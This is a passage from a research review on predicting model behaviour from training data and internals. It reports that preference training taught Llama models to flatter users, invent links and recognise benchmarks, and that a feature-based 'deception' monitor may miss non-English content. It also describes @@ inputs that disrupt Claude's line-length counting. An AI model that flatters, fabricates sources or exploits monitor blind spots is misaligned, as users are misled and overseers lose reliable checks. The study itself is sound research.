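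The reported margin of error, 0.774 to 0.827, is probably too narrow. It treats the 426 questions as independent, but they come from only 27 fine-tuning runs on nine datasets, and six of those datasets are versions of the same collection of conversations. When the researchers divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The method seems to work beyond this test set, but its performance will probably vary considerably from one new dataset to another.

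### From multiple choice to conversation

A model might pick a sycophantic answer from a list without ever writing one in conversation. Chen and colleagues did not score their forecasts against open conversation, but they did test whether the forecasts could help clean up training data. They took 1,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 244 that a classifier flagged using the forecasts, and fine-tuned models on the rest.

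On the multiple-choice questions, this filtering reduced the misalignment that fine-tuning added in all four models tested. For three of them, the reduction was less than 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random reduced it more. The researchers then had another model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning its behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the data, and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is well within the noise.

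These conversations contained little misalignment, so the result is weak evidence against the method. When the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, though again only on multiple-choice questions.

The forecaster also needs someone to name the failure mode, and it needs past results to calculate a base rate. Chen and colleagues propose using breadth to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, but have not tested this. They studied only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so the results may not carry over to larger datasets or to reinforcement learning.

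### Adding the data to the model's activations

An auditor that reads the training examples can miss patterns that mean nothing to a reader but still affect the model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in the starting model's activations. They used datasets that make a model favour pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City, even though people and language models had removed every example that seemed related to the target. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's judgments of the data both failed to detect the bias.

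Their method has three steps:

1. Run the untrained model on the examples and record its activations at the last token of each.
2. Average these activations at every layer, which gives a vector h for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding h to its activations.

At each layer, the activation a becomes a + c·h, where c controls the strength. The forecast is the share of answers that name the target. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

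| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but missed almost all of the increase, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. On average, the forecasts were off by 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change.

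The researchers also chose c by trying values from 0 to 8 and reporting the best result. A forecaster would have to fix c in advance, and the choice matters. In a test with four of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% with c at 1 and 17.6% with c at 2. It fell to zero with c at 3, because strong settings reduce the model's answers to nonsense.

Steering more strongly therefore could not have produced the 98.4%. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and adding a fixed vector to the activations may not reproduce the effect. Similarly, Ward and colleagues found that steering base Llama along the backtracking direction produced no backtracking.

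The New York result probably has a different cause. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data also reduced the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, so most of the drop seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than the biased examples. Compared with the control, the biased data raised the preference slightly, as the method predicted. To predict the final rate, a forecaster would also have to estimate how fine-tuning changes the model regardless of the data, which Chen and colleagues' six harmless datasets measure.

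The method was less consistent on safety. It correctly predicted that harmless instructions without safety topics would make Qwen3-14B less safe than instructions that included those topics. But it also predicted that both sets of instructions would reduce safety more than the two sets of code, when in fact the code reduced it more.

### What preference data will reward

Many developers train models on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model will learn from such pairs. They start from a standard result about the ideal outcome of training with a reward:

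new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β),

where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate properties, each property multiplies the probability of the answers that have it. A property that contributes 0.7 to r/β roughly doubles their probability, since e⁰·⁷ is about 2. This happens whether or not anyone meant to reward the property, so a forecaster can look for whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

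Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for these differences in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They grouped features that tend to be active together and measured how much more active each group was on preferred answers than on rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after training. The differences in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed.

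That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because this kind of training is meant to make a model's answers more like the preferred ones, and the researchers measured the result with the same features and on prompts from the same dataset. It mainly shows that the training worked as intended and that the features can track it.

The specific predictions are more useful. In Dolci, the preferred answer to an unsafe request was often the one that complied, so the researchers expected training to weaken the model's refusals. It did so on separate safety benchmarks, and the same thing happened in other models with up to 70 billion weights. This is better evidence because the benchmarks did not depend on the autoencoder or on prompts from Dolci. Unlike Chen and colleagues' forecaster, the method can also find problems that nobody has named beforehand, but only those for which the autoencoder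 has features.

Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58% of the variation. Some of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, but they included behaviours that an overall average would hide: flattering users who propose speculative physics, writing fan fiction on questionable themes, adding links (almost always invented) to answers on sensitive subjects, and recognising which benchmark a question comes from. All four became more common after training.

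If the forecast has found the cause of a behaviour, removing that cause should prevent the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to do this, including deleting examples and subtracting a penalty from the reward. The best method for each of the four behaviours reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Questionable fan fiction increased even after the researchers removed the matching examples. They found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned there. A forecaster who examines only the next dataset can therefore miss part of the cause.

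### Which questions will go wrong

The quality of a fine-tuned model's answers may vary from question to question. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the starting model's activations on a question can predict how harmful the answer will be after narrow fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice or insecure code, they ran the models on up to 1,414 questions and measured how strongly the activation for each question pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then used regression to relate these measurements to the harmlessness of the fine-tuned models' answers, scored from 0 to 100.

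On questions left out of the fit, the regression accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation. For the model trained on financial advice, the regression's typical error on general questions was 19.7 points, a moderate improvement on the 26.5 points from predicting the average every time. Activations from the original pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model that the researchers fine-tuned.

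The regression uses activations from before fine-tuning, but it is fitted to harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model. So the experiment shows that someone who has tested a fine-tuned model on some questions can estimate how it will do on others. Forecasting before training would require a regression fitted on earlier models and datasets, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. They point out that the starting model alone cannot determine the scores, since different training data produce different patterns from the same model.

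They also compared the test questions with the prompts in the training data. The more a question's activation overlapped with the main directions of the training prompts, the more closely its later shift matched theirs. Halfway through the network, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The overlap is a promising signal because a forecaster can calculate it before any training, but it predicts where the model's activations will move, not whether the answer will be harmful.

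### Behaviours rather than components

Chen and colleagues' forecaster might predict a 71% chance that a model will become more sycophantic. The forecast would be equally correct whether fine-tuning amplified an old persona feature, redirected an existing circuit or built a new one. The vector in *From Data to Behavior* changes every layer at once, and the 150 directions Zhang and colleagues used are random, so neither method singles out a component.

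Bhalla and colleagues come closest, because their predictions are about groups of features. But they measure these features while a model reads finished answers, and a feature that responds to a refusal in a text may not make the model refuse.

One of their experiments shows how hard it would be to go further. Before preference training, they found a direction that made the model refuse when they added it to the activations. They then added it during training, on the preferred answers, in the hope of strengthening refusals. Afterwards, the direction had less effect on refusals than before, and recalculating it from the trained model recovered only some of the lost effect. The researchers suspect that training had worked around the intervention, because the data trained the model to comply. A forecaster would have had good evidence for predicting that this direction would control refusals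 after training, but would have overestimated its influence.

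## Forecasting a trained model's behaviour from its internals

When training ends, a model's components stop changing, but people keep giving it new kinds of input. A component may then affect the output in a way that no test revealed. A forecaster at this stage can study the finished model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps. They trained 270 small transformers on a task with two possible solutions, then tried to predict from each network's attention on familiar inputs which solution it would apply to new ones.

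### Brackets that fit two rules

The networks read a string of round brackets and answer true or false. Two rules could produce the right answers in training:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** in addition, every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match it.

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Equal count requires o(n) = c(n). Nesting requires both this and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

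The two rules give different answers for the string `())(()`. It has three brackets of each kind, so the equal-count rule gives true. The running difference o(j) − c(j) is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The −1 at the third position means a bracket closed when none was open, so the nesting rule gives false.

| Example | Equal count | Nesting | First bracket | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | opening | Training |
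| `()))` | false | false | opening | Training |
| `))()` | false | false | closing | Training |
| `())(()` | true | false | opening | Testing on new data |
| `)(()` | true | false | closing | Testing on new data |

The 270 networks trained only on strings where the two rules agree, and all got at least 99% of such strings right. They had one to three layers with two or four heads per layer, and also differed in their random starting weights, data order and strength of weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero unless the loss keeps them large.

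Li and colleagues then gave each network 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, and measured how often it answered false. Sixty-six networks never did, so they were applying the equal-count rule exactly. Another 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, but only three always did. None of the one-layer networks learned nesting.

### Heads that reveal the rule

A network gives its answer at the end of the string, so the researchers looked at where each head attends from there. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as they do at the third position in the example. A head tracks violations in a string if its attention to them is always above, or always below, its attention to the other positions. A "hierarchical head" does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

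Hierarchical heads are of two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and to the other positions otherwise. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

These heads were a good sign that a network followed nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head.

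The researchers also compared the heads with other predictors. They fitted each predictor on some of the networks and tested it on the rest. They first chose the test networks at random, then tested on networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting set. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked the networks that follow nesting above those that do not.

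| Predictor | Random networks held out | Whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained many networks with the same settings would therefore predict better from the settings than from the heads. When a setting was unfamiliar, predicting from the settings was close to guessing, while the heads still gave a useful ranking. Developers of large models are usually closer to this second case, because they rarely train the same model many times.

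The first column also makes the heads look slightly more predictive than they are, because it includes one-layer networks, which have no hierarchical heads and never follow nesting. The definition of a hierarchical head apparently came from studying this same population, so these forecasts were not blind, unlike some of Howe's.

### What happens without the heads

If hierarchical heads produce the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by flattening the attention of every head, so that each token attended equally to all earlier ones. This weakened nesting in networks with violation-detecting heads but strengthened it in networks with sign-matching heads. The presence of sign-matching heads, the more common type, thus indicates that a network tends to follow the nesting rule, even though these heads weaken it. Flattening one head at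 a time had the same effects, but smaller.

This result depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the heads. They used each head's behaviour on the new strings, but a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, flattening tended to weaken nesting for both types. The paradox occurs in some heads, but most of the heads that a forecaster would rely on seem to be in networks where attention supports the rule.

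The effect of flattening on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers to new strings substantially. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. It may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

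Researchers testing for repurposing should therefore use unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. If they ablate a component before and after fine-tuning but use only familiar inputs, it may seem unimportant even though it controls the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### A shortcut that appears only on new strings

Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. On familiar strings, this shortcut would be right only 75% of the time, because it works for all the true strings but only half of the false ones. The networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so a test on those strings could not have revealed the shortcut.

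Li and colleagues suspect a circuit that the network needed early in training and later learned to suppress on familiar strings but never removed. All 18 networks were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. None of the 60 trained with weight decay used the shortcut at the end, which fits the idea that weight decay erases circuits that no longer help. Many one-layer networks that ended up following equal count also seem to have judged new strings by the first bracket earlier in training.

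Nobody has located this circuit, though, and another explanation is possible. A network might answer true only if the counts are equal *and* the first bracket is an opening one. This combined rule gets every training string right, as the table of examples shows. On the new strings the counts are always equal, so the first bracket alone decides the answer. If so, the network made the shortcut part of its final rule rather than suppressing it, and weight decay removed the shortcut elsewhere because counting alone is enough. To test this, researchers would have to identify the component that reads the first bracket and ablate it on familiar strings.

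Watching the networks train would have given only a weak warning, because a majority of the one-layer networks appear to have passed through the first-bracket stage, and most of the 90 ended up following equal count.

The sign-matching heads need a different explanation, because they became more common with weight decay. Li and colleagues conjecture that they are either by-products of learning to nest or heads that malfunction on new strings. The evidence does not yet favour either explanation. In two-layer networks, weight decay also made nesting more common, so the heads may have become more common only because they accompany it. To show that they are by-products, researchers would need to track them through training and find that they did not help lower the loss when they formed.

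### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because they are the same word here.

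The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

This time, the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that attends strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. They found one in 59 of the 79 networks. Of those 59, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, and 85% of all the networks that did so had such a head.

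These figures are less impressive than they sound because most of the networks moved the main auxiliary. About 53 of the 79 did, as can be inferred from the figures, so predicting it for every network would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% when predicting from the heads. The AUROC of 0.76 also indicates a moderately useful signal.

It isn't clear why these heads predict anything. In every training sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so attending to it is just as useful for a network that follows the simpler rule. By contrast, tracking violations in a string of brackets is useful for nesting but unnecessary for counting. Ablating the heads changed the networks' choices on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and did not change their accuracy on familiar sentences.

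### Predicting which answers are correct

A user can know which rule a model follows without knowing whether to trust a particular answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct were correct, using mechanisms that earlier researchers had found. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model produced an answer in the way it usually produces correct ones.

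Suppose the model has to name the country a city is in. On its way to the answer, it computes an internal representation of the country. The method then works as follows:

1. Using pairs of questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that represents the country. Copying this part from one question to another should change the answer to match.
2. Ask the model a new question, such as which country Arequipa is in, and record its answer, "Peru".
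3. Copy the country part from this question into several questions that the model answers correctly, such as ones about Kyoto and Lyon.
4. Count how often the answer changes to "Peru". If it does so in nine cases out of ten, the score is 0.9.

The activation in the third step becomes

a′ = (I − QᵀQ) · a_known + QᵀQ · a_new,

where a_known comes from the question about Kyoto or Lyon and a_new from the one about Arequipa. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Q selects the directions that represent the country. The copied part therefore comes from the new question and everything else from the old one.

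A high score means the model computed a clear country and that this country is enough to produce the answer. The method does not need the correct answer to the new question. But it is likely to miss some mistakes, because a model that had firmly learned the wrong country for a city would probably pass the test.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. For one change per task, the table compares the AUROC of counterfactual simulation with that of the model's own confidence and that of a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt.

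| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person mentioned only once | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name a city's country | Examples all from Suriname | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | A misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
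| Avoid identifying Harry Potter passages, as instructed | Reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, with a reported average improvement in AUROC of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on tasks with well-understood mechanisms, such as the names task, which uses the indirect-object circuit. The advantage was much smaller on the exam questions, where researchers understand little beyond how the model picks an option. When the exam prompts were unchanged, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, 0.81 against 0.79.

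Confidence tended to be a less reliable predictor when the model was less accurate, which is when a forecaster would need it most. In a further experiment on the city task, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from a single country in the prompt. Accuracy was 89% when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUROC for confidence was 0.90 with the Vietnamese examples and 0.69 with the Surinamese ones, while the AUROC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

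Part of the gain comes from choosing the right features and part from the copying procedure. To separate the two, we can compare probes trained on the causal features with the ordinary probes. On the names, price and city tasks, the probes on causal features had an average AUROC of 0.81 across the six changes, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary probes. On the other two tasks, the two kinds of probe performed almost equally, because the causal features are themselves at the end of the prompt. Any advantage of counterfactual simulation there must come from the procedure.

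### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. But Li and colleagues found useful signals in heads that work against the predicted behaviour or seem to have no effect on it. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the two teams were predicting different things.

Li and colleagues compare many networks. If networks that learn the rule also tend to develop the head, then the head can help predict which networks have learned the rule, even if it doesn't cause them to follow it. Li and colleagues give an example from genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, although the hair itself presumably has no effect.

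Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one model. The same head is present for every answer, so its presence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A useful signal has to change from prompt to prompt, and an obvious candidate is whether the usual mechanism worked on that prompt.

The two papers also use different interventions. Copying a value from one prompt to another tests whether that value is enough to change the answer. Flattening attention tests whether a network needs an attention pattern. A network with backups may not need a pattern it normally uses, so the heads in the English experiment may do more than their ablation suggests.

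Some disagreement remains, because Li and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that *only* causal features can be good predictors. Causal features can also be poor predictors. Huang and colleagues found representations in earlier layers that strongly affected the answer but were little help in predicting whether it was correct. They suggest that the model computes these representations successfully whether or not it later makes a mistake.

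For forecasting, when each method can be used may matter more than this dispute. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer only after the model has given it. Li and colleagues' method uses only familiar inputs, so a developer could apply it before release. Its prediction is correspondingly broad. It covers which rule a network will tend to follow, but not which strings the network will get wrong.

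### An illusion for a language model

Researchers have also used a mechanism in a commercial model to predict a specific mistake. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than visible lines, so it has to keep track of the length of each line. It does this in three steps:

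1. Several attention heads together estimate how many characters the current line has so far.
2. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. The model compares the remaining room with the length of the next word, and starts a new line if the word does not fit.

In the main example, lines are up to 50 characters long and the current one has 42. That leaves eight characters, but the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The model assigns a probability of 0.79 to a new line.

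To find a way to fool this mechanism, the researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. At the end of a line, these heads normally attend to the end of the previous line, where the count should start. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, some of them attend instead to the symbols @@, which mark a place where the count might sensibly restart. The researchers therefore inserted @@ into the ordinary prose of the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, to see whether it would disrupt the count.

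*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that the heads split their attention between the previous line break and the @@, and the model no longer predicted a new line. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. The trick also worked when they asked the model directly which of two lengths was shorter.

To check whether any odd pair of characters would confuse the model, the researchers tested 180 pairs, including @@. Most lowered the probability of a new line somewhat but left it the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly related to code or used as separators, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt it more. This supports the proposed explanation better than the @@ result alone, because it links the size of the error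 to specific components across many inputs.

The @@ case is a good example of a forecast from internals because the researchers named an input, an error and the heads responsible. The heads did what they do in code, but on a text where it was a mistake, so they were not repurposed. This may be one of the easier kinds of unplanned behaviour to predict, since a researcher can look for it by collecting the situations where a component is active and checking in which ones its usual response would be wrong. However, the researchers studied only one model, and they first had to understand the mechanism in great detail.

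The researchers also predicted components they had not yet found. After discovering one boundary head, they worked out that the model would need more. A single head's output is nearly the same with five characters left as with 17, so the model could not rely on it to decide whether a word fits. They then found further heads, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. Here, knowing the task and one component was enough to predict what other components must do, but not where in the network they would be.

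### Will the features hold on new data?

All these methods assume that researchers have correctly identified what a component represents, and that it will represent the same thing on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a translation model. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that detects doctors will then respond to the same training sentences as a neuron that detects men. Researchers can tell which one the model has only by testing it on a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

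Lists of features also have this problem because they depend on the data researchers use to make them. For example, autoencoders trained on ordinary text lack the refusal feature that can be found with chat data. Lee and colleagues note that an intervention can fail for the same reason. A feature that links gender to profession in one dataset may do something else in another, so changing it might not remove the bias. They argue that claims about a model's internals should predict results on new inputs and be specific enough to be proved wrong.

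Features found in large models sometimes respond to the same concept in kinds of input that weren't used to find them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on text processed by Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training included no images. Many of the features respond to the same concept in several languages. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes. They also warn against concluding much from a feature for deception, because a model can represent lies without telling any.

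Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested the labels that researchers rely on to search such lists. A language model usually writes these labels after reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Karne compared features of Gemma 3 27B on English, Russian and Serbian versions of 300 sentences. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change while the words and meaning stay the same.

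Sentences with the same meaning activated many of the same features across languages. On average, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the features active in either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The features' labels were less dependable. Features labelled with a subject failed to respond to a paraphrase in Serbian up to four times as often as to one in English. They also failed to respond to text in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as to text in Latin script.

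The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. Karne chose features that had already responded to the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which gave those languages an advantage, and describes the gap as an upper bound. The study also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded only to earlier tokens would count as a miss. Neither problem obviously favours one Serbian alphabet over the other, so the smaller difference between alphabets is more reliable. A monitor that relied on a feature labelled "deception" could therefore work well in English but miss some of the same content in Serbian, and its users could not tell this from the label.

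Labels can also be too vague to explain what a feature does. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by reading the text that activated them. They had to test the features on artificial text with lines of known lengths to see the differences. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same mechanism in open models and found that automatic labels often miss a feature's role in counting.

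### Tasks that the researchers chose

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew roughly what to look for. Li and colleagues built their tasks around two rules, and Huang and colleagues used mechanisms others had already worked out. Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking because the model does it well and the text is easy to vary. A developer who wants to know how a new model will behave on unfamiliar inputs has no such list of rules and mechanisms. Similarly, nobody would have known to look for the backtracking direction in base Llama.

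Even in the bracket task, the list of candidate rules was incomplete. Li and colleagues expected the networks to follow either the equal-count rule or the nesting rule, but 18 networks judged by the first bracket. A forecaster choosing only between the two expected rules would have been wrong about all 18, however good the evidence from the heads. Huang and colleagues hope that automated methods will propose mechanisms in future. Their results on exam questions suggest that even a partial description can help a little.

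A planned competition would test such methods on harder problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose to give entrants a mathematics problem from an olympiad or similar contest and a model that has solved it. Entrants would have to predict whether the model will still answer correctly when the organisers change details of the problem, such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. The organisers plan to use at least eight strong models and 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. They plan to keep 30 secret for the final test.

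Their first trials, on a model with 8 billion weights, suggest the task is difficult. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may be no better than guessing, and the gap between the two methods could be due to chance. Both methods are starting points for entrants to improve on. Neither uses a known mechanism for solving the problems, and using one gave counterfactual simulation its largest advantage.

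## Whether some new uses are unpredictable in principle

Most of the forecasts described so far depended on someone naming a behaviour, rule or component to look for. Better methods may reduce this dependence, but if Stuart Kauffman is right that nobody can list a thing's uses in advance, some new uses can't be predicted by any method. A second argument, from machine learning, is that training data don't fully determine the resulting network. A third, from computer science, is that no program can determine how every other program will behave.

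### The uses of a screwdriver

People use screwdrivers to turn screws, but also to open tins of paint, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, call the number of such uses "indefinite". They mean that nobody can know all the uses beforehand, without claiming that the number is infinite. Their other example is an engine block, which can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight can't deduce that it will crack coconuts, because that also depends on its hard, sharp corners.

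Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, had already applied this idea to evolution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What counts as a use of a part depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.
2. Both keep changing, and each new use makes further uses possible.
3. The uses have no natural order, so no procedure can list them all.
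4. A law that predicts how something will change requires a list of its possible states.
5. Therefore, no law can predict which new uses will arise.

One of Longo and colleagues' examples is the swim bladder, which gives a fish neutral buoyancy and evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some of these lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that selection could turn into a new organ. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in them. They argue that nobody could name every reuse of this kind that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because nobody could name all the environments in which selection will act, or know when the list was complete.

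This argument also applies to neural networks, even though their designers know how many weights they have and which tokens they can produce, because a list of a system's possible physical states doesn't tell us their uses. We can easily specify the set of all proteins 200 amino acids long, although Longo and colleagues calculate that the universe could not make them all in 10³⁹ times its lifetime. But that list would not show which proteins will end up in the motor that drives a bacterium's flagellum. Similarly, a list of every possible setting of a network's weights would not include uses such as backtracking or flattery.

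### Forecasting without a complete list

The fourth premise is doubtful, because a forecaster can assign probabilities without naming every possibility. Suppose someone watches people use screwdrivers in a workshop 1,000 times, and sees 900 uses on screws, 60 as a lever, 30 as a scraper and 10 of other kinds. They could forecast that the next use has a 90% chance of being on a screw, 6% as a lever, 3% as a scraper and 1% something else. The last category covers any use that doesn't fit the first three, including those nobody has thought of. However, the forecast doesn't specify what those other uses will be, and it may be badly wrong in a different setting, such as a prison.

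Longo and colleagues accept that physicists can assign probabilities even when they don't know how many particles a system will contain. They argue that this works because physicists know what properties an extra particle would have, whereas nobody knows in advance what properties a new biological function would have. Roli and colleagues add that a program could keep updating its estimates of how well engine blocks work as paperweights without ever arriving at their use for cracking coconuts, and that nobody could deduce a prior probability for that use.

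This seems correct for a specific use that nobody has imagined. But for broad kinds of use, forecasters can estimate the probabilities from past cases instead of deducing them. Chen and colleagues' forecaster did this for 16 named kinds of misbehaviour, with an AUROC of 0.80. Williams and colleagues even covered the "other" category, predicting that any new kind of misbehaviour would be very rare.

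Kauffman's own ideas have led to a model of how often new things appear. He calls whatever is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, represent it as an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with N₀ balls, each a different colour.
2. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour.
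3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a colour new to the urn.

*Twitter as an innovation process with damping effect* gives a general formula for the probability that the next colour will be one nobody has drawn. For this urn, it becomes

(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + ρt + (ν + 1)D),

where t is the number of draws so far and D the number of different colours drawn. If N₀ is 10, ρ is 4 and ν is 2, and 100 draws have produced 20 colours, the probability is 50/470, or about 11%.

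Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of words in texts, songs people played, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags people attached to web pages. In all four, the number of different items grew more slowly than the number of events, as the model predicts when ρ is larger than ν. Related items also tended to occur close together, which an extended version of the model reproduces. The model predicts only the rate and pattern of novelty, because the colours carry no information about what the new things are. Tria and colleagues say they did not try to model exaptation itself.

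Kauffman did help to write a model of exaptation. Gabora, Scott and Kauffman (2013), in *A Quantum Model of Exaptation*, borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that exaptation depends on quantum physics. They represent a trait's potential as

|Ψ⟩ = Σ aᵢ|φᵢ⟩,

where each φᵢ is a form the trait could take, and the size of aᵢ determines the probability of that form in a given context. They acknowledge that the model has limited predictive value because its user has to list every context. It can therefore provide probabilities for the contexts on the list, but none for the rest. Someone forecasting what a network's components will do after the next round of training faces the same problem if the developer has not yet chosen the data.

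### Whether an algorithm can find a new use

Roli and colleagues also draw a much stronger conclusion, that only organisms, not AI systems, can find new uses. They argue that an algorithm can only combine properties and relations that its designers supplied, explicitly or implicitly. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might learn that the block is hard and sharp and that it can move to the left, but the robot has no way to tell which of these facts will be useful. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also can't tell whether it is making progress, so it can succeed only by luck.

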